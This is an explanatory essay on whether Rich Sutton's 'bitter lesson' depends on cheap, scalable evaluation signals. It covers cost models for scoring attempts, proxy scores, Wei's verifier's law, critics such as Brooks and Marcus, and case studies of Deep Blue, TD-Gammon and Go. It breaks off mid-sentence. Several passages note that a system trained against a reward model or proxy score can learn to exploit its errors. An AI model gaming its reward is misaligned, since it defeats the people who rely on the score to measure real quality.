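# Does the bitter lesson presuppose a scalable evaluation signal?

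## The essay and the question it raises

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that improve with more computation eventually beat systems that have researchers' own knowledge of a domain built into them. The name comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for his work as a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow.

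Sutton took his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In all four, a researcher can tell fairly easily whether a program did well. For much of the work that people now want to hand to AI, such as writing a business plan or a research proposal, nobody can tell at a glance whether the result is good, and finding out may take years. It is therefore unclear whether general methods win wherever computation keeps getting cheaper, or only where a machine can score huge numbers of attempts using few resources. If the second is true, Sutton relied on a condition that he did not state.

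### Sutton's argument

Sutton attributes the success of general methods that use computation to its price, which has fallen exponentially for decades. This trend generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He says most researchers work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case building in domain knowledge would be one of the few ways to get better results. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, vastly more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better.

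He grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but in practice they do, partly because time spent on one is lost to the other and people grow attached to the approach they have invested in. Hand-built knowledge (rules, features or structure that researchers write in from their own understanding) also tends to complicate a system in ways that leave it less able to use extra computation.

Sutton draws four historical observations from the four fields. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and researchers enjoy doing it. In the long run, it plateaus and even holds back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning. The lesson is bitter because researchers wanted a different approach to win.

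Sutton writes that search and learning are the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily". He thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so he advises researchers to stop building in simple theories of space, objects or symmetry, and to build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover such things. He notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter at every place in an image, along with certain kinds of invariance. Both reflect human insight about images, yet he still counts vision as a case of the lesson, so his advice leaves room for some built-in knowledge, and the difference between a general method and a hand-built one is a matter of degree.

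Anna Rogers's *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts) distinguishes two readings of the essay. The "soft" reading, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation, is the only one in Sutton's text. Some people take the essay to make the "hard" claim that scale is all you need. Rogers also notes that Sutton warns against using the knowledge of the researchers who build the system, but says nothing about what other people put into the data it learns from.

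### The restatement of August 2026

Sutton has since partly closed that gap. In August 2026 he and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of the company Oak Lab, discussed the essay on a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton told the hosts that the essence is to avoid being distracted by human knowledge and to work on methods that scale with computation, which can include fancy algorithms. When one host, Alfred Lin, added "Rather than scaling with data", Sutton corrected this to "Rather than scaling with human input."

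The correction matters because data and human input are different. A robot can produce data from its own experience without human help, whereas text on the internet grows only as fast as people write it. That is why Sutton called large language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, but were then limited by the finite stock of human writing.

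The speakers came close to discussing scoring once, when they talked about synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program generates. Javed objected that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good, and that at present people decide. Another host, Sonya Huang, asked whether the loss curve, the record of a model's error during training, doesn't already show which data is good. Javed answered by asking who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on vacation. That is a fair point about who supplies the examples, but Huang had asked what scores them. The Next Web remarked in *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix ... is 'a big mistake'* that Sutton's objection to synthetic data is weakest in mathematics and code, because answers there can be checked.

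Human input can reach a system as rules, as examples to learn from, or as judgments on its attempts. Sutton criticized the use of rules in his 2019 essay and extended the criticism to examples in his 2026 remarks. Nobody on the podcast asked him about judgments. If the contrast covers judgments too, then a method that needs a person to rate every attempt fails by his standard, however general its algorithm.

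### Search, learning and the numbers that guide them

Search means trying candidates until one passes a test or scores better than the rest. To find a factor of 8,633, a program can divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until the twenty-fourth try, when it finds that 89 divides the number exactly. The program needs no insight into the number, and a faster computer finds the factor sooner. Learning means adjusting the numbers inside a program so that it improves with experience. A spam filter that lets through a message about a lottery prize can raise the weight it puts on the word "lottery", and after many thousands of such corrections it will catch most spam without anyone writing a rule.

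Both procedures depend on an evaluation signal, meaning any number used to judge how good an attempt was. These signals differ greatly in what they measure.

A prediction loss measures how far a model's prediction was from recorded data. Suppose the record contains the sentence "The train leaves at noon", and a language model that has seen the first four words gives the word "noon" a probability $p$. The usual loss is

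$$L = -\ln p,$$

so a model that gave "noon" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and one that gave it 0.05 has a loss of about 3. Training pushes the number down. The loss says nothing about whether the train really leaves at noon, or whether anyone caught it.

An outcome score says whether the attempt achieved the goal. A won chess game is one. The procedure that produces the score is a verifier, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on the technique, writes the simplest version as

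$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\},$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ is the answer, and the score is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. If $x$ is "factorise 8,633" and $y$ is "89 × 97", the verifier only has to multiply. Proof checkers and test suites for software do the same job for harder tasks. Such scores are sparse, as the same text warns: a forty-step argument with one slip gets a 0 and no hint about where the slip was. Scoring each step separately gives more guidance, but step scores are harder to collect and, if somebody specifies them badly, easier to exploit.

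A proxy score correlates with what is wanted but is not identical to it. In chess, the total value of each side's pieces is a decent guide to who is winning, but by that count a player who gives up the queen to force checkmate appears to be losing. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, described the problem in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). The test for checkmate is simple, but programs cannot look far enough ahead to use it on every move, so they judge unfinished positions by measures that are "approximate, and often erroneous".

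For tasks like writing a helpful reply, the common proxy is a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgments to predict what people would prefer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, contrasts reward models with checking programs, which return the same score every time and use very little compute. A reward model only approximates human preferences, and the system being trained can learn to exploit its errors.

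A signal is scalable if it can score many more attempts without a matching rise in human labour or waiting time. If a person spends one minute judging each of a million attempts, the job takes nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. If a program needs one second for each and runs on a thousand machines, the job takes about 17 minutes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists software tests, formal proof checkers and the rules of games among the signals of success that don't require a new human judgment for each attempt. Waiting time matters as much as labour. A new variety of wheat doesn't need a human rater, but each test of it has to wait for the yearly harvest.

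### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Sutton never names an evaluation signal in the essay as a condition of the lesson. He comes closest in his paragraph on Go, where he mentions that programs used self-play to learn a value function, an estimate of how good a position is. He also says that the methods must be able to find good approximations, but he doesn't say what makes an approximation good. Given his other work, he probably took the signal for granted rather than thought it unimportant. His reward hypothesis, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues examine in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. He had also written notes in 2001 on why an AI system must be able to verify its own knowledge.

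Whether that leaves a hole in the argument depends on which of three claims a critic has in mind:

- (a) Search and learning need some number to improve on.
- (b) Search and learning need an outcome score that is cheap at scale.
- (c) Sutton's examples all come from fields with clear scores, so his evidence is selected.

Claim (a) is close to a definition. Newell and Simon define stating a problem as specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and solving it as generating something that passes the test. Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning* gives the standard formulation by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell: a program learns from experience if its performance on some class of tasks, according to some performance measure, improves with that experience. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Learning Issues*,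 likewise lists a measure of improvement among the components of any learning problem. So the essay does presuppose a signal in this sense, but this rules out very little, because any large body of text supplies a prediction loss.

Claim (b) is much stronger, and it could be false. It is the core of the "verifiability reading", on which the bitter lesson holds only where a scalable evaluation signal exists. On the rival "compute-and-data reading", growth in computation and data explains the lesson, and scoring is at most a background condition. The technical texts on verifiers show that outcome scores are easy to obtain in some fields and that training works well there. This doesn't establish (b), which also requires general methods to fail, or at least stall, where such scores are missing. A system that beat its hand-built rivals while training on prediction loss alone would be evidence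 against (b).

Claim (c) concerns the evidence. Drew Breunig's *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) argues that the objective is easy to quantify in the fields Sutton cites, since a win at chess or Go is unambiguous, speech can be compared with written text, and people can label most of what appears in a picture. This seems right, but "easy to quantify" covers quite different cases. The rules of chess determine the winner of any number of games without human judgment. A person has to label a photograph before a program can check any number of attempts against that label.

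The selection may also be partly unavoidable. Showing that one approach overtook another requires measuring both, so a field without an agreed score could hardly have given Sutton a clear victory to report, even if general methods had won there. Researchers also pick tasks because they can check the results. *What Broke & Why* advises readers to make a task verifiable if they can, and says that most of its own tasks were chosen partly because they could be checked.

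Even if (c) is true, (b) doesn't follow, because a record drawn only from scored fields doesn't show what happens in the others. The scored fields also share other features. Breunig points out that they are easy to represent as data. Rogers notes that in games a program can generate unlimited data, and Sutton said on the podcast that in games and mathematics the effects of each move are already known. Any of these features could explain why the general methods won, so settling the question requires the details of each case, not just a list of successes in these fields.

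### Four questions for each case

1. What was scored? The answer may be a prediction, an outcome or a proxy, and a single system often uses more than one of them at different stages.
2. What did each score cost, and who supplied it? A rule of the game, a paid labeller and a laboratory measurement can all produce a clear number, at very different prices.
3. Did the hand-built rivals have the same score? If both sides could measure their attempts equally well, the score may have been necessary for the general method's win, but it can't explain by itself why that method won and the others lost.
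4. What changed when the general method overtook them? If the score had been there for decades and only the computation had grown, the compute-and-data reading gains. The verifiability reading gains if the computation was already plentiful and the win came soon after somebody found a cheap way to score attempts.

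## The argument for a hidden premise, and the argument against

The verifiability reading starts from the fact that every attempt costs money to make and to score. Sutton's essay discusses only the first cost. When computation gets cheaper, a program can make more attempts for the same money. But if a person has to judge each attempt, each judgment costs as much as before, and judging eventually takes up nearly the whole budget.

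### When scoring costs more than computing

Suppose a laboratory has a budget $B$, each attempt costs $c$ in computation, and scoring it costs $h$. The laboratory can then afford

$$N = \frac{B}{c+h}$$

scored attempts. Here are some invented figures for a budget of 10,000 dollars:

| Cost of scoring one attempt | Attempts if computing costs 1 dollar each | Attempts if computing costs 0.1 cent each |
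|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 909 | about 1,000 |
| 0.1 cent | 9,990 | 5,000,000 |

With a specialist who charges 10 dollars per judgment, a thousandfold fall in the price of computation buys about 10% more attempts. With an automatic check that costs a tenth of a cent, the same fall buys 500 times as many. However cheap computation becomes, the laboratory with the specialist can never afford more than $B/h$ scored attempts, which is 1,000 here. (Computer engineers know the same pattern as Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part was taking.)

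So a lot depends on whether $h$ falls with $c$. If a program does the scoring, it probably will, because scoring is then just more computation. But a specialist's fee depends on wages, and the wait for a harvest doesn't get shorter.

However, the formula includes the number of attempts but not their quality. A laboratory can also spend cheap computation on better attempts, for example by training a larger network to write the drafts that the specialist reads. The best of a thousand drafts from a good writer will usually beat the best of a thousand from a beginner, and the specialist charges the same to read either set. A defender of the verifiability reading can fairly ask where the writer's skill came from, since some signal must have guided the earlier practice. But if that signal was a prediction loss, this only shows that learning needs some number to improve on, which nobody disputes.

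### When the score is inaccurate

A cheap score is of little use if it picks the wrong attempts. In the simplest model of this problem, a program makes $N$ attempts, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $G$ be the true quality of an attempt and $P$ its score, both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $r$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{best}}] = r \times \mathbb{E}[\text{maximum of } N \text{ standard normals}].$$

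Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give a short proof. Joint normality allows one to write

$$G = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is the part of the quality that the score misses, and is independent of $P$. Choosing the attempt with the highest $P$ therefore does nothing for $Z$, which still averages zero. What remains is $r$ times the winning score.

The expected maximum is about 2.51 for 100 attempts and 3.85 for 10,000. If essays have true marks that average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 100 has a true mark of about 75 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 89. A perfect judge would pick those essays. If the judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true marks, the chosen essays average about 63 and 69. With a correlation of 0.9, the essay chosen from 100 averages about 73, so in this example raising the correlation from 0.5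 to 0.9 helps more than making 100 times as many attempts.

Extra computation can make up for a poor score. The judge with a correlation of 0.5 needs roughly two million essays to match a perfect judge with 100. Reddy M and Karmakar also derive a simpler rule, $N^{1/r^2}$, which would give 100 million, but they warn that it holds only for very large numbers and overstates the penalty at practical sizes. If each essay costs a tenth of a cent in all, the total rises from 10 cents to about 2,000 dollars.

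That is a large penalty, but in this model progress doesn't stop. As long as $r$ is above zero, more attempts produce a better result on average. Taken at face value, this version of the argument supports only the weak conclusion that general methods gain less from each unit of computation where scores are poor.

The assumption of joint normality is a problem because it implies that the link between score and quality is the same at the top of the range as in the middle, and selection picks from the top. Suppose a program scores essays by their length and the rarity of their words. This may work tolerably well for ordinary school essays. But if another program is free to write anything and produces a million texts, the highest score might go to a very long string of obscure nouns. As Reddy M and Karmakar acknowledge, true quality can then fall as the number of attempts grows, whereas the formula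 allows only a slower rise. The formula can also be too pessimistic. In one of their tests, the scores of language models acting as judges had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the truth, yet using those scores to pick the best of 32 answers still gave 74% of the gain from a perfect score. The judges were much better at recognising the best answers than the overall correlation suggested.

Games don't have this difficulty. As Drew Breunig notes in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, it doesn't matter if a program finds a way to game chess, because the rules have no loopholes. The final result correlates perfectly with what the players want, even at the extremes. Few other scores have this property, so success in games is weak evidence about what happens under a score that correlates well but imperfectly with what people want.

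### Sutton's Verification Principle

Sutton proposed a condition very close to the supposedly hidden premise in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), more than seventeen years before the essay. Under his Verification Principle, an AI system can learn and maintain only what it can check itself. If the system can't tell whether it is working properly, a person has to find and correct its errors. The system then can't grow beyond what people can monitor and understand, which is the same limit as the ceiling $B/h$.

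Sutton's main example in the 2001 note was chess. In many early programs, the programmers wrote down what kind of move to make in each kind of position. As they added more advice, the rules interacted in unforeseen ways, and the programs needed constant repair. Programs that searched didn't need such advice, because the search showed which moves led to good positions. Sutton explained their success by their ability to check their own choices. His 2019 essay uses the same history but attributes their success only to cheaper computation. The two explanations are compatible, since searching is a way of checking that uses computation.

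Sutton thought that search leaves some things unchecked. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could verify its choice of move but not its scoring function, which people had tuned by hand. The backgammon program TD-Gammon could also assess and improve its own scoring function. Programmers could tell both machines exactly what each legal move would do, but Sutton pointed out that nobody can do this for everyday actions, such as driving to work when the traffic is unknown.

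In a companion note from the previous day, Sutton (2001) explained why verification is so hard to provide. Giving a system a way to check a fact may take an enormous amount of machinery, even though adding the fact takes only one line. To check a stored statement that the lunchroom is one floor down, a robot has to find the stairs, open doors, get round people and recognise a lunchroom. Even with these abilities, it needs a test of whether it has arrived.

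He also gave the example of a chair. A vision system that recognises chairs still relies on people to say which of its answers are right. A robot that can try to sit down can measure for itself whether it succeeded, and use the result to improve its recognition of things to sit on.

Sutton requires that the correction come from the system's own experience, which is not quite the same as requiring an easily obtained outcome score. The robot makes a prediction about its own action ("I can sit on this") and finds out whether it was true, without trying to win anything. It could test many other beliefs in the same way.

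A prediction loss on recorded text doesn't satisfy Sutton. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a language model does exactly what Sutton wants when it predicts the next piece of text and adjusts to the surprise. Sutton replied that the next word is what the model ought to say, whereas he wants a prediction of how the world will respond. He argued that without a goal there is no right or wrong, and no better or worse. Patel has a point, because there is a recorded answer and training does correct the model towards it. But they were disagreeing about what a prediction must be about, and Sutton was not denying that the loss is a usable number.

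He returned to the subject in August 2026 on the Sequoia Capital podcast, where he said the big question about any knowledge-based system is what keeps its knowledge correct. In a large language model, he said, people ensure this during post-training (the further training that follows learning from text) and then freeze the result. He had made much the same complaint in 2001 about Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts that people enter and maintain by hand. Since he held this view before the essay and still held it seven years after, it is unlikely that he left it out because he had changed his mind.

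However, the Verification Principle is not clearly a missing premise of the bitter lesson. The principle concerns what a system needs to maintain its knowledge without people. A system could lack this and still outperform every hand-built rival. Sutton seems to allow for this when he counts language models as partly a positive example of the lesson.

### Later versions of the reading

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, was early to object that Sutton's examples come from "closed-ended" domains such as games, object classification and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended (*The Next Decade in AI*, 2020). His example was GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Told that six frogs were on a log, two left and three more joined, it put the total at seventeen. Language models have since improved so much that this kind of failure no longer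 supports his case.

His distinction also doesn't match the one between tasks with a score and tasks without. The frog question has a single right answer that a program could check. Marcus also mentions the Apollo 13 mission, where engineers had to improvise an air filter before the astronauts ran out of air. That problem had a very clear test of success, but the engineers lacked both the time for thousands of attempts and a stock of similar cases to learn from. The lack of time fits the verifiability reading, since a signal isn't scalable if nobody can use it more than a few times. The lack of similar cases is a data problem that better scoring wouldn't have solved.

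The AI researcher Jason Wei turned the idea into a rough law in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do, while others are easier to do than to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to verify. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. The "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

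Wei lists what makes a task verifiable:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check tracks real quality closely.
- Solutions can be ranked, and don't merely pass or fail.

The speed and capacity of the check correspond to $h$ in the cost formula, plus the waiting time that the formula leaves out. $r$ corresponds to how closely the check tracks quality. Wei doesn't treat the ability to rank as essential, because averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a graded number.

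Wei also usefully amends the simple cost argument by noting that people can often do the work of checking in advance. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is tedious, but a good set of test cases, once written, can check any number of solutions. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier illustration spends half of its 10,000 dollars on writing tests, after which each attempt costs a tenth of a cent to make and a tenth of a cent to check. It can still afford 2.5 million attempts. A general method is limited by the human work that each further attempt requires, so a field can need a lot of expert judgment at the start and still benefit from cheap computation later.

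As evidence for the law, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also says, a benchmark without an agreed, quick and reliable check would struggle to become popular, so there are hardly any popular hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. The second half of the law is also hard to refute, because someone can always claim that an unsolved task wasn't solvable. Even if it is true, it leaves open whether general methods stall where checking is hard.

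Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took a similar position in November 2025. He argued that conventional software automates what a programmer can specify, while neural networks automate what somebody can verify. According to *The bitter lesson boundary is a gradient, not a binary*, an entry on a personal notes site, his conditions are that a program must be able to start the task afresh, repeat it efficiently and receive a reward for each attempt. Karpathy accepted that a model may also get better at an unverifiable task by generalising from other tasks or by imitating people, though he expected those routes to be weaker. His claim is about speed, so steady but slower progress on unverifiable tasks would not contradict it.

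The notes site applies the idea directly to Sutton's lesson and makes it a matter of degree. Its scale runs from exact, easy checks through proxy scores, user feedback and long-delayed results to impressions and anecdotes alone. According to the entry, the lesson is strongest where a decent training signal exists, and a proxy score can be good enough. The entry recommends investing in measurement before capability, on the grounds that guidance is scarcer than computation. It also acknowledges that the link between signal strength and where the lesson will hold is still a conjecture, and that people often learn how good a score is only after using it at scale. This version is more plausible than a strict one but harder to test, because every partial success is consistent with it.

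### The case for computation

The text of the essay supports the compute-and-data reading. Sutton calls the falling cost of computation the "ultimate reason" for the lesson. When Patel summed up the essay as saying that careful tuning by researchers scales much worse than computation, which grows exponentially, Sutton agreed. He added later in the interview that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70. This doesn't prove that he was right about the cause, but it means that anyone who puts scoring at the centre is correcting his explanation.

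There is also an argument from timing. The rules of chess determined the winner of a game as clearly in 1950 as in 1997, so they can't explain why general methods won at the end of that period and not at the beginning. Available computation, however, increased enormously. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that a program built like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. If he is right, a perfect and readily available outcome score was not enough to make that method competitive until much more computation was available.

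The argument shows less than it seems to. A lake's latitude is the same all year, so it can't explain why the lake froze in January and not in July, but it does help explain why that lake freezes at all when a lake in Kenya doesn't. Similarly, the outcome score may not explain when general methods succeeded at chess, but it may still explain why they succeeded at chess before business strategy. Testing this requires comparing different fields rather than tracing the history of one.

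Part of the signal also changed. The rule for who has won a game stayed the same, but programs also need scores for unfinished positions. People tuned Deep Blue's scoring, while later programs learned their own. The argument from timing is therefore much weaker for the scores that guide a search from move to move than for the final result.

Nielsen's example of factorisation is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks a good verifier is enough. One multiplication checks an answer, yet Nielsen says that human understanding of the problem has contributed far more to progress than Moore's law. One could reply that factoring isn't AI, but he regards that as defining the problem away. The example doesn't contradict the verifiability reading, which is only the claim that a scalable signal is necessary. It does count against Wei's inference from "easy to verify" to "AI will solve it", unless the solution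 is allowed to consist of methods that people worked out.

Nielsen also complains that when Sutton calls general methods "ultimately" the most effective, he could mean in five years or in a hundred. If general methods are still behind in some field, a supporter of the compute-and-data reading can say that the computation hasn't arrived yet, and a supporter of the verifiability reading can say that the field has no good score. Neither explanation is worth much unless its supporter says in advance what would count against it.

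### Both sides had the same score

Hand-built systems in the fields Sutton discusses had to meet the same standard as their rivals. A chess program full of expert advice plays under the same rules as one that mostly searches, and anyone can see which wins. If both had the same readily available outcome score, it is hard to see how that score could have favoured either one.

The best reply is that having a score doesn't guarantee being able to use it. Suppose two programs each lose a thousand games overnight. One can learn by adjusting its parameters after every game, so by morning it has made a thousand corrections. The other consists of hand-written rules, so somebody has to read the games, work out which rule was at fault, and rewrite it without breaking the others. Most of the results will go unused because nobody has time to look at them.

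The cost formula makes this more exact. Let $p$ be the price of having a person study a result and change the rules. A hand-built system then gets

$$M = \frac{B}{c+h+p}$$

improvements from the budget. If $p$ is 100 dollars and both computing and scoring cost a tenth of a cent, 10,000 dollars buys about 100 changes to the rules, against 5 million attempts by the general method. No further fall in the price of computing or scoring will help the rule-writers noticeably. If scoring also costs 100 dollars, the general method gets only 100 attempts, and the rule-writers get 50 changes. Since a person who understands the field makes better changes than a program that is close to guessing, the 50 might well be worth more than the 100.

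So a score that both sides share can still favour the general method if the score is cheap. This answers the objection to the verifiability reading, but it doesn't make scoring more important than computation. If $c$ is 100 dollars and scoring is almost free, the general method again gets 100 attempts. Expensive computation and expensive scoring limit it in the same way, and only facts about a field can show which was the obstacle. The reply also works for any number that a program can use without help, including a prediction loss, so it doesn't support the claim that general methods need cheap outcome scores in particular.

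Patel asked Sutton about goals that take years to reach, such as a startup that might pay off once in ten years. Sutton answered with temporal-difference learning, which he helped invent. A program learns a value function that predicts the final result, and whenever a step raises that prediction, the rise acts as an immediate reward for the step. Capturing a piece in chess raises the predicted chance of winning, so the program can learn from the capture long before the game ends. Computation can thus turn one late score into many early ones, and a supporter of the compute-and-data reading can fairly say that scarce scores are less of an obstacle than they appear.

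But the technique still needs final outcomes to correct its predictions, even though it learns more from each one. A chess program can finish millions of games and correct its value function against the results, while a founder who sees one company through every ten years gets very few corrections. If the value function is wrong about which steps lead to success, the program will consistently reward the wrong steps.

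### Replies that put data or prior knowledge first

Some early critics thought Sutton had left out something other than scoring. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), he argued that deep learning had only moved human ingenuity to a different part of AI, since people still design the network for each kind of problem and assemble the training sets. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), which replied to both men a few days later, took Brooks to mean that the successful systems worked because of these human choices.

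Brooks cited a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign. A human driver knows that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network couldn't use this, because the colour of a pixel depends on the light as well as on the object, and tens of millions of training images had not been enough to teach it to separate the two. In his view, better training sets would only shift the human work into collecting images and "encoding what we want the system to learn in the labels". He concluded that one should count all the resources a solution uses, including human effort and energy.

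Brooks doesn't mention evaluation signals, but an image classifier learns from labels and is scored against them. His complaint about labels is close to saying that Sutton counted $c$ but left out $h$. He goes too far when he says that labelling builds in knowledge just as much as programming a rule does. A label records what is in a picture, not how to recognise it, and the same labels can train many different networks. The total effort also depends on how often people have to repeat the work.

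Two physicists and machine learning researchers, whom Nielsen quotes from Twitter, suggested that whether the bitter lesson applies depends instead on prior knowledge. Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist, said that some problems are close to hopeless for standard deep learning but work once researchers build in the relevant symmetries. A symmetry is a change that makes no difference to the answer. If rotating a system doesn't change its physics, a network with that fact built in can treat all the rotated versions as one case, while a network without it must learn each version from examples. Cranmer thought that learning without built-in symmetries might take exponentially more data and computation. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically.

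Cranmer's example was lattice field theory, in which physicists represent space and time as a grid of points to calculate how particles behave. It bears on the verifiability reading because the theory's own equations give the relative probability of any candidate state of the grid, so a program can score any number of candidates without a human judge. Hand-built knowledge still made the difference. Rezende's condition would explain this, but the availability of a score wouldn't. Sutton could answer that the extra computation will come in time, but if the need grows exponentially with the size of the problem, waiting for cheaper chips probably wouldn't be enough.

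In her ICLR Blogposts article, Anna Rogers argues that large language models work because of the scale of human writing, not computation alone. If the bitter lesson is right in general, she adds, this dependence on people ought to be a serious weakness. She doesn't think synthetic text removes this dependence, since the model that writes the text learned from people. In her ICLR Blogposts slides, she specifies that synthetic text can teach a model the form of a summary, but the facts in the summary still have to come from humans.

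Games cannot be used to distinguish her explanation from the verifiability reading, because a chess program that plays itself generates both new positions to learn from and results to score them by, and both are easy to produce. Distinguishing the two explanations requires cases where training data is plentiful but scores are not, or the reverse. Internet text, for example, provides trillions of words but no record of whether most of them achieved anything, while a proof checker can score any number of proofs in a field where people have written very few.

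## Chess and Go, where the rules decide who won

The rules of a game determine the final result, and a few lines of code can compute it from a finished board. A game-playing program also uses scores for unfinished positions. The rules don't supply these, so either a person has to write a scoring function or the program has to learn one.

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the standard design of chess programs to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function tries out moves and replies, and an evaluation function assigns a number to each position the search reaches. Today's chess programs still have both parts. The biggest change since the 1990s is in where the evaluation function comes from.

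### Deep Blue

Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second, according to slides from the Hot Chips conference. Its predecessor Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first chess machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament, examined about 700,000 a second.

Deep Blue could search 36 billion positions in three minutes. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, however, so searching every line would use up those 36 billion positions before reaching a depth of seven moves, counting each side's moves separately. Deep Blue skipped lines that it could prove irrelevant, but this can at best roughly double the depth. Nearly every line therefore stopped before the game was over, at a position that still needed a score.

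People wrote the rules that the chess chip used to score positions. Its designers aimed to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, along with terms for every known weakness of chess computers. They ranked chip speed as "secondary".

Deep Blue is a mixed example of the bitter lesson. It searched on a scale that no earlier chess machine had reached, as Sutton emphasises, but hand-built knowledge guided the search. Such knowledge can scale in one respect, because once engineers have built a rule about king safety into a chip, the chip can apply it millions of times a second without further human work, much as one set of test cases can check any number of programs. Improving the rule still takes a person's time.

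### TD-Gammon

Backgammon programs could not search deeply. There are 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so the number of continuations multiplies by several hundred at every turn. A program had to judge positions well without looking far ahead.

Gerald Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes two attempts to do this with a neural network. His first program, Neurogammon, learned from recorded games between experts. TD-Gammon played against itself and learned from the results, using Sutton's temporal-difference method. After each move it changed the network's weights $w$ by

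$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k.$$

Here $Y_t$ is the network's forecast of the result at move $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the direction of weight change that raises an earlier forecast, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches.

Suppose the network puts White's chance of winning at 0.6, and one move later at 0.5. The program uses this difference of −0.1 to lower its forecasts for the positions just before. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next forecast, so if White wins from a position rated at 0.9, the last correction is +0.1. Every other correction compares two forecasts, so the program gets information about who actually wins only from the final result.

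TD-Gammon started with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in human games. After 200,000 games, a network given only the number of pieces at each place on the board played about as well as Neurogammon, which was trained on expert games and used hand-made features. With those features added, TD-Gammon became far stronger than any earlier program. In a 40-game session, version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Tournament players also gave up an opening move that experts had favoured for 30 years because of TD-Gammon's analysis.

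The stronger versions of TD-Gammon used Neurogammon's features, which makes the two programs easier to compare. TD-Gammon, which learned from the results of games, was much stronger than Neurogammon, which learned from experts' moves. This favours an outcome score over a prediction loss, at least in backgammon. But TD-Gammon could also play as many training games as time allowed, while the supply of expert games was limited, so the type of score may not explain the whole difference.

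Tesauro also noticed that rules for scoring a finished game are no use if the program never finishes one. In backgammon, the dice and the forward movement of the pieces bring even a random game to an end. In a game without dice, two random players might repeat the same moves forever, and the network would have nothing to learn from. He also expected chess and Go to be harder because the value of a piece depends much more on the pieces around it than in backgammon. Early experiments in both games were encouraging, but no program that learned only from self-play beat the best existing programs until 2017.

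### From random playouts to AlphaZero

Search-and-evaluation programs struggled with Go because nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for it. According to Plaat, an advance came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. In the basic form of this method, the program judges a position by playing random moves from it to the end of the game, many times over. If White wins 600 of 1,000 playouts, the position scores 0.6 for White.

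This fits the verifiability reading well. The rules of Go had always determined the winner of a finished game, and the new method used computation to turn that result into a score for unfinished positions, without asking an expert. Programs became much stronger but then stayed around the level of strong amateurs for years, so an easily computed score based on the results of finished games was not enough for them to improve further.

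DeepMind added neural networks. Its program AlphaGo, which learned first from expert games and then from self-play, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. David Silver and his colleagues then built AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games at all. It learned by repeating four steps:
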